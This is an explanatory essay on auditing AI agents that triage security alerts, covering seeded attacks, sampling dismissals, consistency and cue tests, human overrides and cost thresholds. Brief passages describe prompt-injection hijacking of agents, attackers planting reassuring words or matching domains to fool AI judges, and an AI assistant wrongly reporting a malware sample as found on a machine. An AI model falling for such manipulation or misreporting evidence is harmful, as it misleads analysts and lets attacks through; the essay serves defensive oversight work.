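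Asking for reasons works less well against an agent's general tendency to trust things that look credible. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that plausible-sounding methods and figures swayed models' judgments of sources about equally with and without reasoning. An attacker could presumably exploit the same weakness with a convincing email, and the agent's stated reasons might repeat the attacker's story.

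People can also teach reasons to others, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses' cues, or turn them into rules, as Saul and colleagues did with Gemini's reasoning about malware. If an agent had noticed the link between faulty web requests and attacks and put it into words, its SOC would have had a rule that anyone could check against old alerts and apply with almost no effort.

Asking for readable reasons can lower accuracy. When Khanna and colleagues let software optimise their model's instructions for accuracy alone, it produced rigid numerical cut-offs that were right 87.5% of the time. When they also required the instructions to encourage broad, sensible reasoning, accuracy fell to 72.0%. Further training raised the readable version to 87.7%, but they did not give the rigid version the same training, so we don't know whether the readable version would still be less accurate if both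 were trained. Errors in the rigid rules would also be easy to show, because anyone can check a numerical cut-off against past cases.

Finally, the person affected by a verdict may need a reason to contest it. If an agent locks an employee out of her account, she can't rebut a 92% probability of intrusion, but if the agent says that she logged in from two countries within an hour, she can explain that her company's remote-access software made it look that way. It matters a great deal here whether the reason is faithful, because if something else drove the verdict, she could disprove the stated reason and still be locked out again the next day.

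## How can a judge that cannot explain itself be audited?

A team can audit such a judge by measuring its track record separately for each kind of task. Missed attacks are the hardest part of that record to measure.

### Random checks of dismissals

The agent that judges 100,000 events a day and misses four of the ten attacks has about 99,000 dismissals. If the team investigates 1,000 of them at random, it will find 0.04 missed attacks on average, so about 96% of such audits will find nothing. If the agent missed all ten attacks, about 90% would still find nothing. An audit that finds nothing is therefore almost no help in telling a mediocre agent from a useless one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four missed attacks, the team would have to investigate about 52,000 dismissals.

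Random checks work much better when attacks are more common. If 2 of every 88 closed alerts are attacks, as in the small example of 100 alerts, a random sample of 200 will include four or five attacks on average, and only about 1% of such samples will include none.

Some security companies already check samples of their work. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how Expel, which monitors other organisations' networks, applies ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods. In its example, a SOC handles about 500 alerts a day, inspects 20 and passes the day's work if it finds no more than four defects. This is a reasonable way to check whether people follow procedure, but if one alert in 100 were a missed attack, 82% of the daily samples would contain none. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) reports that Intezer, a vendor of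 AI triage, has its analysts check a random 5% of all alerts. Any particular missed attack then has a 95% chance of not being checked.

Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, describes a more selective system at the security provider InfoGuard, where software picks cases at random each week but picks critical ones more often. He also recommends stricter inspection when batches fail and lighter inspection when quality stays high. Adjusting inspection this way is sensible for common faults but risky for rare ones. A sample too small to catch missed attacks will probably look clean for months, leading the team to check even less.

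The auditors shouldn't know the agent's verdicts, but they will if the audit includes only alerts the agent closed. The team should therefore mix in some alerts it escalated.

### Checking the riskiest dismissals

A team can find more missed attacks by checking a larger share of the dismissals that the agent rated most likely to be attacks. Suppose the team sorts the 99,000 dismissals by the agent's own probability of an attack, and three of the four missed attacks are among the 1,000 highest. The fourth is among the other 98,000. If the team investigates 500 chosen at random from each group, it will find about 1.5 missed attacks on average, compared with 0.04 if it chooses 1,000 at random from all the dismissals.

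The team can't scale up that result directly, because 1.5 attacks in 1,000 checks would suggest about 150 among all the dismissals. It can correct for this by weighting each checked case by the number of dismissals it represents. The team checked 500 of the 1,000 dismissals in the high-risk group, so each attack it finds there counts as 2. It checked 500 of the 98,000 in the other group, so each attack there counts as 196. The average estimate is then 1.5 × 2 + 0.005 × 196, or about 4, which is the correct total.

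A single audit's estimate can still be far off, because very large weights make it unstable. Usually the team will find nothing in the larger group and estimate a total between 0 and 6. About once in 200 audits it will find the fourth attack, which will add 196 to the estimate.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided cases into groups and weighted the cases within each group, so that a case three times as likely to be picked counted a third as much. They tested this on a private dataset where the model was wrong in 0.44% of cases. With 500 checks, the estimate's mean squared error was about a sixth of that from random sampling, which would have needed roughly 3,200 checks to do as well. On a small medical dataset, weighting by risk alone did slightly worse than random sampling, apparently because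 the risk scores were a poor guide to the errors, but adding groups fixed this.

The simplest version is to divide cases into bands by score and check the same number in each. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) did this in a simulation with ten bands of 60 paragraphs each to estimate how well a language model found discussions of wages. Its estimates of recall varied less than half as much as those from random sampling.

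These gains are not large enough for the rarest attacks. The four missed attacks are about 100 times rarer than the errors in the private dataset. Even with a sixfold gain, 1,000 checks would find only as many attacks as about 6,300 random ones, which is a quarter of an attack on average. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) develops a method for cases as rare as one in a million that uses the answers so far to choose what to check next, but it still needs some indication of where the rare cases are.

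An agent's own score doesn't reveal a mistake when the agent is confidently wrong, as ModernBERT was about many unfamiliar attacks. The team should therefore also sort dismissals by risk factors that don't depend on the agent, such as how valuable the machine is and how rare that type of alert is.

### Seeded attacks

Seeded attacks, which the team plants among ordinary alerts, measure recall directly, however rare real attacks are.

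If an agent misses a share p of attacks, the probability that it catches all n attacks in independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible is the one at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives the "rule of three", p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If an agent catches all of 300 seeded attacks, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate on such attacks is below about 1%.

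The limit rises quickly once the agent misses some attacks:

| Misses in 300 tests | Observed miss rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The tests must be independent, and many aren't. In SIR-Bench, the agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, but Begimher and colleagues made all the cases by varying 129 patterns. If all variations of a pattern succeeded or failed together, there would be at most 129 independent tests, and even a perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below 2.3%.

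The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. The agent missed 2 of the 54 attacks involving malicious files, so its miss rate for that type could plausibly be as high as 11%, even if the cases were independent. The main test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* included only two alerts in which an intruder gained extra privileges. An agent that caught both could still have a miss rate of 78% on such alerts.

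Even within one type of attack, small changes in how the attack is made can affect detection. *SoK* (2025) found that phishing detectors' results changed when researchers rewrote the same messages by a different procedure, or used a different language model to generate the messages from the same prompts. A team that seeds phishing written by one model shouldn't assume that its agent will catch phishing written by another.

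A judge may be able to identify a seeded attack from its setting alone. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a benchmark of records of AI agents' actions, some of them after hidden instructions had hijacked the agent. It tested a trivial classifier that recognised only the simulated setting, such as a particular set of bank accounts, and repeated the most common label for that setting in the training data. The classifier was right 86% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common label overall. A SOC could create the same problem by launching every seeded attack from the same test machine and then tuning its agent on the results. It should run harmless activity from that machine too, and check whether a simple rule could pass the test.

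### Repeating the question

A consistency test needs no correct answers. The team submits the same alert several times and counts how often the verdict changes.

Identical runs can give surprisingly inconsistent results. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a language-model agent ran ten identical scans of a software library for security flaws. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings, but only 56 of the 243 places flagged in the code appeared in all ten scans. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that none of its models gave consistent results over three identical runs. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), on average, about 81% of ten runs agreed with the most common verdict.

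Decision models seem more consistent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the decision model Jev graded the same chemistry answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, gave identical answers in two runs a few minutes apart. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model, gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items from other tasks.

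The team should then reword the question without changing its meaning. *JudgeSense* (2026) did this with 25 AI judges. It also measured how often each judge agreed with itself when the wording stayed the same, because some verdicts would have changed anyway. Compared with that baseline, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when the judges had to choose a level on a scale.

Asking the logically opposite question is a harder test. An agent that gives a 3% probability that a login is hostile should give a 97% probability that the login is not hostile. Ding and colleagues found that Bongard answered only 45% of such reversed questions correctly after its first stage of training and 71% after its second.

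Inconsistency shows that some verdicts must be wrong, but consistency doesn't show that they are right. An agent that dismisses everything is perfectly consistent.

Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three language models 84 of the items on which Jev had made its most confident grading errors. The other models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Human graders had disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Still, a SOC that uses a second AI to audit the first may miss many mistakes because both models make them. Disagreement between the models is more useful because it can help the SOC choose which alerts people should check.

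### Changing one cue at a time

A cue test shows what a verdict depends on. The team takes a set of real alerts and changes one detail that should matter, for example by replacing a familiar laptop with an unknown one. It then takes the original alerts and changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the ticket number. The first change should usually raise the judge's estimated probability of an attack, and the second should leave it about the same.

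Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested language models trained to resist prompt injection. They put two harmless questions in one prompt. After this training, a version of Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second, up from 0.5% and 4%. Injected instructions often come late in a text, and the model had learned this pattern from its training data but applied it to harmless questions too.

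The same researchers inserted words that are common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into harmless prompts. As a control, they inserted technical words of similar length. The suspicious words raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the control words had no such effect. The control ruled out the possibility that any odd extra word would cause a refusal.

Attackers can exploit cues that they control. For example, they can register a domain name that includes a reassuring word such as "official". *ClaimMirage* (2026) found that such claims can change language models' threat judgments. A security team could add these words to the names of known malicious sites, or remove them, and check whether the judge's verdicts change.

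A cue can be present in the training data without the model using it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, sentences containing "never" were more often contradictions. The researchers had a language model propose many such cues and kept those with a reliable statistical link to the answer. They then edited each cue out of real examples without changing the meaning and measured how much the verdict changed. Of ten cues, one model relied on nine and another on six, although both had learned from the same data. So a SOC can't infer an agent's shortcuts from its training data alone.

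*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a tiny edit resembling random noise can reverse a verdict without revealing anything about the cues the model normally uses. A convincing cue test therefore makes realistic edits to many alerts and checks whether the verdicts shift consistently. Even then, it finds only the cues that somebody thought to test.

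### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find these cues by examining the network itself. This can reveal a cue that nobody would have thought to test, such as the empty spaces in files that Perasso and colleagues' malware detectors relied on.

It is harder to tell from a network's internal state why it reached a verdict. Ding and colleagues examined an internal summary that the model Bongard forms after reading a question. Bongard answered one set of multiple-choice questions with 99.6% accuracy, yet the summary was more similar to the internal state for rejecting a wrong option than to the one for accepting the right option. The deciding information was elsewhere in the network, so someone who looked only at this summary could easily have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

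Further training made the summary match the answers much better, but Ding and colleagues have not yet shown that this improved the model's decisions. So a network's internal states can become easier to read without its judgments becoming more reliable.

For now, looking inside a model seems most useful for suggesting cues it may rely on, which the team can then test by changing them. This requires access to the model's internals, so a SOC can examine an open model such as Bongard but not Jev, whose internal design TypeSafe keeps secret.

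### When an audit expires

An audit applies only to the agent and environment it tested, so it expires when either changes enough to affect the verdicts. Suppose a team runs 100 seeded attacks a month and the agent catches them all for three months. Those 300 tests put its miss rate below 1%. But if the vendor replaced the model after the second month, only the last 100 tests apply to the new model, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises to 3%.

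The vendor may change the model without announcing it. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that most of the models they tested had names that didn't specify a fixed version, so the same request might get a different verdict later. A team should use a fixed version where it can. It should also rerun a set of old alerts regularly and compare the number of verdicts that change with the number that change in ordinary repeats. Without that comparison, it couldn't tell how many of the changes were due to an update.

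An audit can also become invalid when the agent's instructions change. One of the prompts in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) told the model to judge emails mainly by whether the link's domain matched the sender's. An attacker can pass that check by registering one domain and using it for both the sender address and the link. A good record under other instructions would be little evidence of how the agent handles such an email under this prompt.

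Changes outside the agent are harder to notice. The team can watch the agent's average score, the share of alerts it closes and the mix of alert types. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro point out that monitoring without labels can raise an alarm but doesn't directly measure the error rate. Moving a company's files to a cloud service may set off the alarm even though the agent is still working well. Attackers who find a blind spot may not set it off, because a few more missed attacks hardly affect the share of alerts closed.

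Fresh seeded attacks are a better test. If an agent normally misses 5% of them, it will miss about 5 in a monthly set of 100. A team that raises an alarm at ten or more misses will get a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the miss rate rises to 15%, the team has about a 94% chance of noticing within the first month. Smaller increases will take longer to detect.

### An audit plan for one agent

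Suppose an agent triages 3,000 alerts a day and closes 2,700 of them, or 81,000 a month. The team treats the 2,000 riskiest closed alerts as a separate group. The sample sizes below are a reasonable starting point.

| Check | Sample | When | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded attacks | 60 different attacks of each of five types | Before use and after any major change | Miss rate below 5% for each type and below 1% for this mix |
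| New seeded attacks | 20 of each type | Monthly | No large fall in recall |
| High-risk closed alerts | 200 of the 2,000 | Monthly | Fewer than 1.5% of this group are attacks |
| Other closed alerts | 300 of the 79,000, at random | Monthly | Fewer than 1% of this group are attacks |
| Repeats and rewordings | 200 alerts, each repeated five times and reworded three ways | Before use and after any major change | Fewer than 1.5% of alerts get conflicting verdicts |
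| Cue tests | 100 alerts for each of ten irrelevant cues | Before use and after any major change | Each cue changes fewer than 3% of verdicts |
| Old alerts with known answers | 500 | Weekly | No obvious change in the agent itself |

The monthly random check can detect only large failures, because if even 1% of 79,000 closed alerts were attacks, the team would have missed 790. Each attack the team finds counts as 10 missed attacks if it was in the high-risk group and about 263 if it was in the other group.

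If each of the 500 monthly investigations takes 20 minutes, they will occupy about one full-time analyst. Triaging all 90,000 alerts by hand, at five minutes each, would take 7,500 hours a month.

A SOC with a tenth as many alerts can't simply cut every sample to a tenth, because the rule of three depends on the number of tests. Thirty clean checks would only show that the error rate is below about 10%. The SOC could spread 300 checks over ten months, but the agent or the attacks would probably change before it finished. It would do better to share the cost of seeded attacks with other customers of the same vendor and use its analysts' time to check closed alerts from its own network.

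## When should a person overrule the agent?

A person should overrule the agent when she knows a specific fact that it lacked, or can show that its information was wrong, and this would change the verdict. A feeling that the verdict is wrong may justify a quick check, such as a phone call, but it rarely justifies overruling the agent.

### The broken-leg rule

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 monograph showed that formulas usually beat clinicians, also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be unreasonable to keep the 90% estimate, however good the formula's record. Broken legs are too rare to have affected the formula, but this one makes the trip very unlikely, and his doctor can confirm the injury.

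A person may have grounds to overrule the agent when they know a relevant fact that it can't see. For example, they may know that a night-time login was to the account of an employee on parental leave, while the agent has no access to leave records. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also counts errors in the data as grounds for an override. If a faulty database placed a login in the wrong country, the agent may have based its judgment on that false location.

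Working in odds shows how much a new fact should count. Suppose the agent's 3% probability of an attack is well calibrated, which means odds of about 1 to 32. If the new fact is 100 times as likely to accompany an attack as a harmless login, the odds become about 3 to 1, and the probability rises to 76%. Suppose instead that the analyst has only a bad feeling, which she gets about 60% of attacks and 40% of harmless logins. That multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the probability rises to just 4.4%. Even that is too high if she feels uneasy because of the late hour, since the agent has already taken the hour into account.

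Extra information helps less often than people expect. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) point out that in most of the 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, the clinicians had all the formula's data and more. The formula still did as well or better in 128 of the 136. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' college grades after interviewing them and reading their files. An equation using only an aptitude score and a school grade record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. The interviews probably gave the counsellors many impressions but few facts that would justify overruling the equation.

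An attacker can fake a reason to overrule the agent. If the agent flags a foreign login, a message from the employee's account saying that she is travelling would explain it, but an intruder could have written that message, so the analyst should confirm the trip through another channel.

### Judges who override an algorithm

The best field evidence on overrides comes from bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large US city who saw an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges made the final decision and often overrode the recommendation. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

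Bail records have the selective labels problem. But judges received cases more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could use outcomes from lenient judges' cases to estimate the risk among defendants whom stricter judges detained. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge who merely preferred to release more people would not look less accurate for that reason.

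About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some people can improve on a good one.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.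 Similarly, after a widely reported breach, SOC analysts might start reopening harmless alerts that resemble it.

Judges predict what people will do, whereas an analyst usually judges something that has already happened and can often check it, so analysts may do better than the judges did. But to learn which analysts' overrides are useful, a manager has to check how often they turned out to be right, because neither seniority nor how often an analyst disagrees with the agent shows this.

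### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

People did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk reports uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, which made some scores wrong.

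De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

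They could do this without knowing about the fault. They had the call itself and could look up the correct records, so they didn't need the score to judge the family's situation. Their decisions followed the risk scores more closely after the tool was introduced than before, so they were not simply ignoring it.

This result is compatible with the judges' poor record. Angelova and colleagues measured overrides of an algorithm that was working normally, while De-Arteaga and colleagues studied cases where the algorithm had bad data and the call screeners had good data. A security analyst is in the call screeners' position only if she can see the original logs. If she sees only the agent's summary, she will probably repeat the agent's mistakes.

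*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a SOC where an AI assistant drafted verdicts for analysts. In one ticket, a computer had contacted a harmless website that some malware also uses. The alert linked to a sample of such malware as background information, and the assistant reported the sample as though it had been found on the computer. The analyst could see from the original evidence that nothing connected the sample to the computer, and closed the ticket as benign.

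### Do people and AI do better together?

Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If a reviewer overturns verdicts at random, 95% of her overrides will be wrong. Her overrides improve the results only if more than half of the verdicts she overturns were wrong, so she has to find cases where the agent's error rate is over ten times its average. Reopening a dismissed alert is worthwhile at a lower error rate, because a needless investigation usually does much less harm than a missed attack.

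Experiments suggest that people often fail to meet this standard. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better judge, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better judge.

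*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the review by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had also tested the AI alone. Results also varied a lot between experiments.

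People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, but it fits the broken-leg rule. An analyst can add evidence by phoning the employee, whereas rereading the same log fields mostly repeats work the agent may do better.

### The phishing triage trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment, a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that judges suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono ran the trial for Microsoft with 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 real emails and could earn more by being fast and accurate.

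Bono divided the analysts into three groups. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, without any AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it called malicious listed first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in that order but didn't know an agent had arranged them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes to see how people would respond. He reversed some verdicts and attached plausible explanations taken from similar emails. Each analyst's queue included one phishing email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

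The headline 550% gain in efficiency means that assisted analysts, who read only what the agent flagged, catch 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as control analysts, who read everything. This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent's precision and recall are both 80% and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, 83% of the gain comes from not reading the emails that the agent dismissed.

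The assisted analysts actually judged all 25 emails, so Bono could also measure how the verdicts affected them.

| Email | Called malicious by analysts who saw the verdict | Called malicious by the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, labelled malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Phishing, wrongly labelled harmless | 54% | 83% |

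A "malicious" label made little difference to the analysts' answers. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, so they don't seem to have accepted the label automatically. But when phishing emails were wrongly labeled "harmless," analysts missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group.

Bono concludes that people don't need to see the emails an agent calls harmless, because they will mostly agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes these emails without review. But the same figures could also mean that human review was a weak check on dismissals. If so, removing that review means dismissals need some other check.

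The size of the gap depends on how accurate the agent is. An agent that judges 500 emails, 100 of them phishing, with 80% precision and recall would dismiss 400 emails, including 20 phishing emails. At the rates in the trial, analysts reviewing those 400 would catch about 11 of the 20 and raise about 53 false alarms if they saw the agent's verdicts, or catch about 17 and raise about 133 false alarms if they didn't. Even when analysts see the verdicts, review would catch over half of the phishing that would otherwise get through, though it would take considerable time.

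The false alarms also suggest that the "harmless" label mostly made analysts more reluctant to call an email malicious, without making them much worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones. Psychologists measure that ability with a statistic called d′, which is 0 for guessing and doesn't depend on how readily a person says "malicious". I calculated d′ from the group averages as about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the analysts who saw the label. Some of their reluctance was reasonable, since they had been told that 95% of these verdicts were correct.

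In real use, people would probably catch fewer of the agent's misses than they did in the trial. Bono made the trial's wrong dismissals from phishing emails that the agent had recognised, and emails that really fool an agent may well fool people too. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* provides a little evidence from live work, where an AI assistant and analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. In all seven, the assistant's draft was "malicious" and the analyst's verdict was "benign". No analyst changed a "benign" draft to "malicious". Perhaps all those drafts were right, but we would also expect this pattern if people rarely question a "benign" draft.

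A SOC that stops reviewing dismissals therefore needs blind audits and seeded attacks in place of that review.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

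De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mainly in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, and algorithm aversion mainly in predictions about what people will do. Alert triage is mostly diagnostic, so automation bias seems the greater danger. In the 2026 study *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, SOC practitioners ranked over-reliance above hallucination as a concern about language models.

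The same person can accept too much of an AI's advice at one time and too little at another. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 cases each with a simulated AI assistant. For each case, a doctor gave a diagnosis, saw the assistant's answer, made a final decision, learned the correct diagnosis and then rated their trust in the assistant. In cases where the doctor had first disagreed with the assistant, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

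Those doctors learned the truth after every case, but SOC analysts mostly learn only of an agent's false alarms. They may therefore come to trust its dismissals too much and its escalations too little, and so may dismiss real attacks that it has caught. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% of practitioners described significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, and false positives were among the main complaints.

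The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. If reopening an alert requires a form and a manager's signature while leaving it closed takes one click, analysts will leave more alerts about real attacks closed.

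Training may help too, although the evidence is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. West Point cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as background in AI. The cadets differ from the public in many ways besides military training, so the study can't show why they followed the wrong advice less often.

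### What explanations do to reviewers

Explanations can make either bias better or worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some settings but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. For example, the explanation "The employee visited this country in March" is useful if the analyst can look up the trip in seconds. An explanation such as "The sender's branding is consistent with a professional newsletter" is harder to refute, because good phishing also has consistent branding.

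Srinivasan and Thomason varied an AI assistant's explanations according to the user's trust. When trust was low, the assistant gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In studies of doctors and laypeople, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, but they didn't help people who trusted the assistant too little. The method is hard to use in a SOC because it depends on people reporting their trust after each case. The researchers tried to infer trust from users' behaviour, but their estimates weren't accurate enough.

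A simpler method is to have the analyst record her own verdict before she sees the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It takes more time because she can't start from the agent's answer, so a SOC would probably have to reserve it for a sample of alerts or the most serious ones.

### How reviewers lose their skill

An analyst who sees only what the agent escalates loses much of the practice and feedback she needs to judge its dismissals. If the agent passes on 300 of 3,000 daily alerts, she no longer sees the 2,700 it dismisses. She can't learn what normal activity looks like on her network from unusual cases alone, and she gets no feedback on attacks the agent dismisses. She may still be good at recognising the agent's false alarms, because she sees those every day.

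Dean De Beer, co-founder of the security company Command Zero, makes a similar argument about junior analysts in Security Point Break's *Balancing AI Efficiency and Human Judgment in Cybersecurity*. He argues that automation removes the repetitive investigations they learn from, so there may be fewer skilled senior analysts later. This is plausible, but he offers no data, and direct measurements of deskilling in SOCs appear to be lacking. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

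Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers could lose skill when an agent takes over their work. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught a larger share of the phishing than their seniors did, by eight or nine percentage points. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported emails. If so, recent practice helped more than years in the profession, and analysts would lose that advantage if an agent did the work. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research on knowledge work in which people who had fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. A reviewer who relied on such help might not notice that her skill was declining.

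Allegheny County's call screeners had learned to assess families before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore ask whether workers who start after its introduction would do as well. A SOC faces the same problem with each new recruit, since its current reviewers may be good at overruling the agent only because they used to do the agent's job.

A SOC can preserve some of this skill by regularly giving every reviewer some unfiltered alerts without the agent's verdict, then telling the reviewer what a full investigation found. Alerts from the team's audits would work well, since the team already investigates them.

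The SOC also needs to measure how well analysts catch the agent's mistakes. De Beer suggests tracking how often they override the agent, because a rate of zero may mean they have stopped challenging it. It may also mean the agent made no mistakes they could have caught. Planting wrong verdicts among the real ones, as Bono did, is a clearer test. If a reviewer overturns 17 of 20 planted dismissals in January and 11 of 20 in June, she may be losing her skill, but a fall of that size could still be chance. Combining several reviewers' results would show sooner whether the team as a whole is getting worse.

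## When may a verdict lead to action without review?

A verdict may lead to action without review when a wrong action would do too little harm to justify the effort of a review, or when the verdict is so likely to be right that checking it isn't worth the effort. The harm from possible mistakes therefore matters as much as the agent's accuracy.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an event is an attack, F the cost of acting against a harmless event, and M the cost of failing to act against a real attack. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to:

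p > F / (F + M)

Chowdhury and Tanvir apply this rule to alert triage. In their example, a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an analyst should escalate an alert once the probability of an attack reaches 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose M is 200. Isolating a laptop from the network interrupts one employee's work, so F might be 1, and isolation is justified when the probability of attack exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. Stopping a payment server halts the company's sales. If F is 500, the probability must exceed 500/700, or about 71%. A 10% probability of attack is therefore enough to isolate the laptop but not to stop the server.

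The rule also shows that the agent was probably wrong to close the night-time login alert, even if its 3% estimate of an intrusion was accurate. Suppose the agent could have made the user sign in again with a second proof of identity, at a loss of 1 if the login was harmless, and that ignoring an intruder means a loss of 200. Closing the alert then has an expected loss of 6, while the extra sign-in has an expected loss of 0.97.

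M should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If the intruder has already copied the payroll files, M for isolating the laptop may be only 20, and the threshold rises to about 5%. F can also grow with repetition. F is 1 for isolating one laptop, but isolating 500 on the same morning could shut down the company, and an attacker who knew what triggers isolation could cause that shutdown deliberately. A team should limit how many machines an agent can isolate in an hour without a person's approval.

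### When a person can check first

The rule so far lets the agent either act or do nothing. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) adds human review as a third choice for software that attacks a system to find its flaws and has to decide which findings are real. The same reasoning works for alerts. If a review costs R and gives the right answer, the agent should act on an alert without review only when (1 − p) × F is less than R, and dismiss an alert without review only when p × M is less than R.

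If R is 2, the agent should stop the payment server without review only above 99.6%, and leave it running without review only below 1%. Between those limits, a person should review the verdict first. For the laptop, a wrong isolation has a loss of 1, which is less than R, so the agent should isolate it and let someone investigate afterwards.

The threshold for acting without review is lower when waiting would allow more damage. If an attack on the server would do another 100 units of damage during the review, the threshold falls from 99.6% to 83%.

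### Why dismissal needs a very low probability

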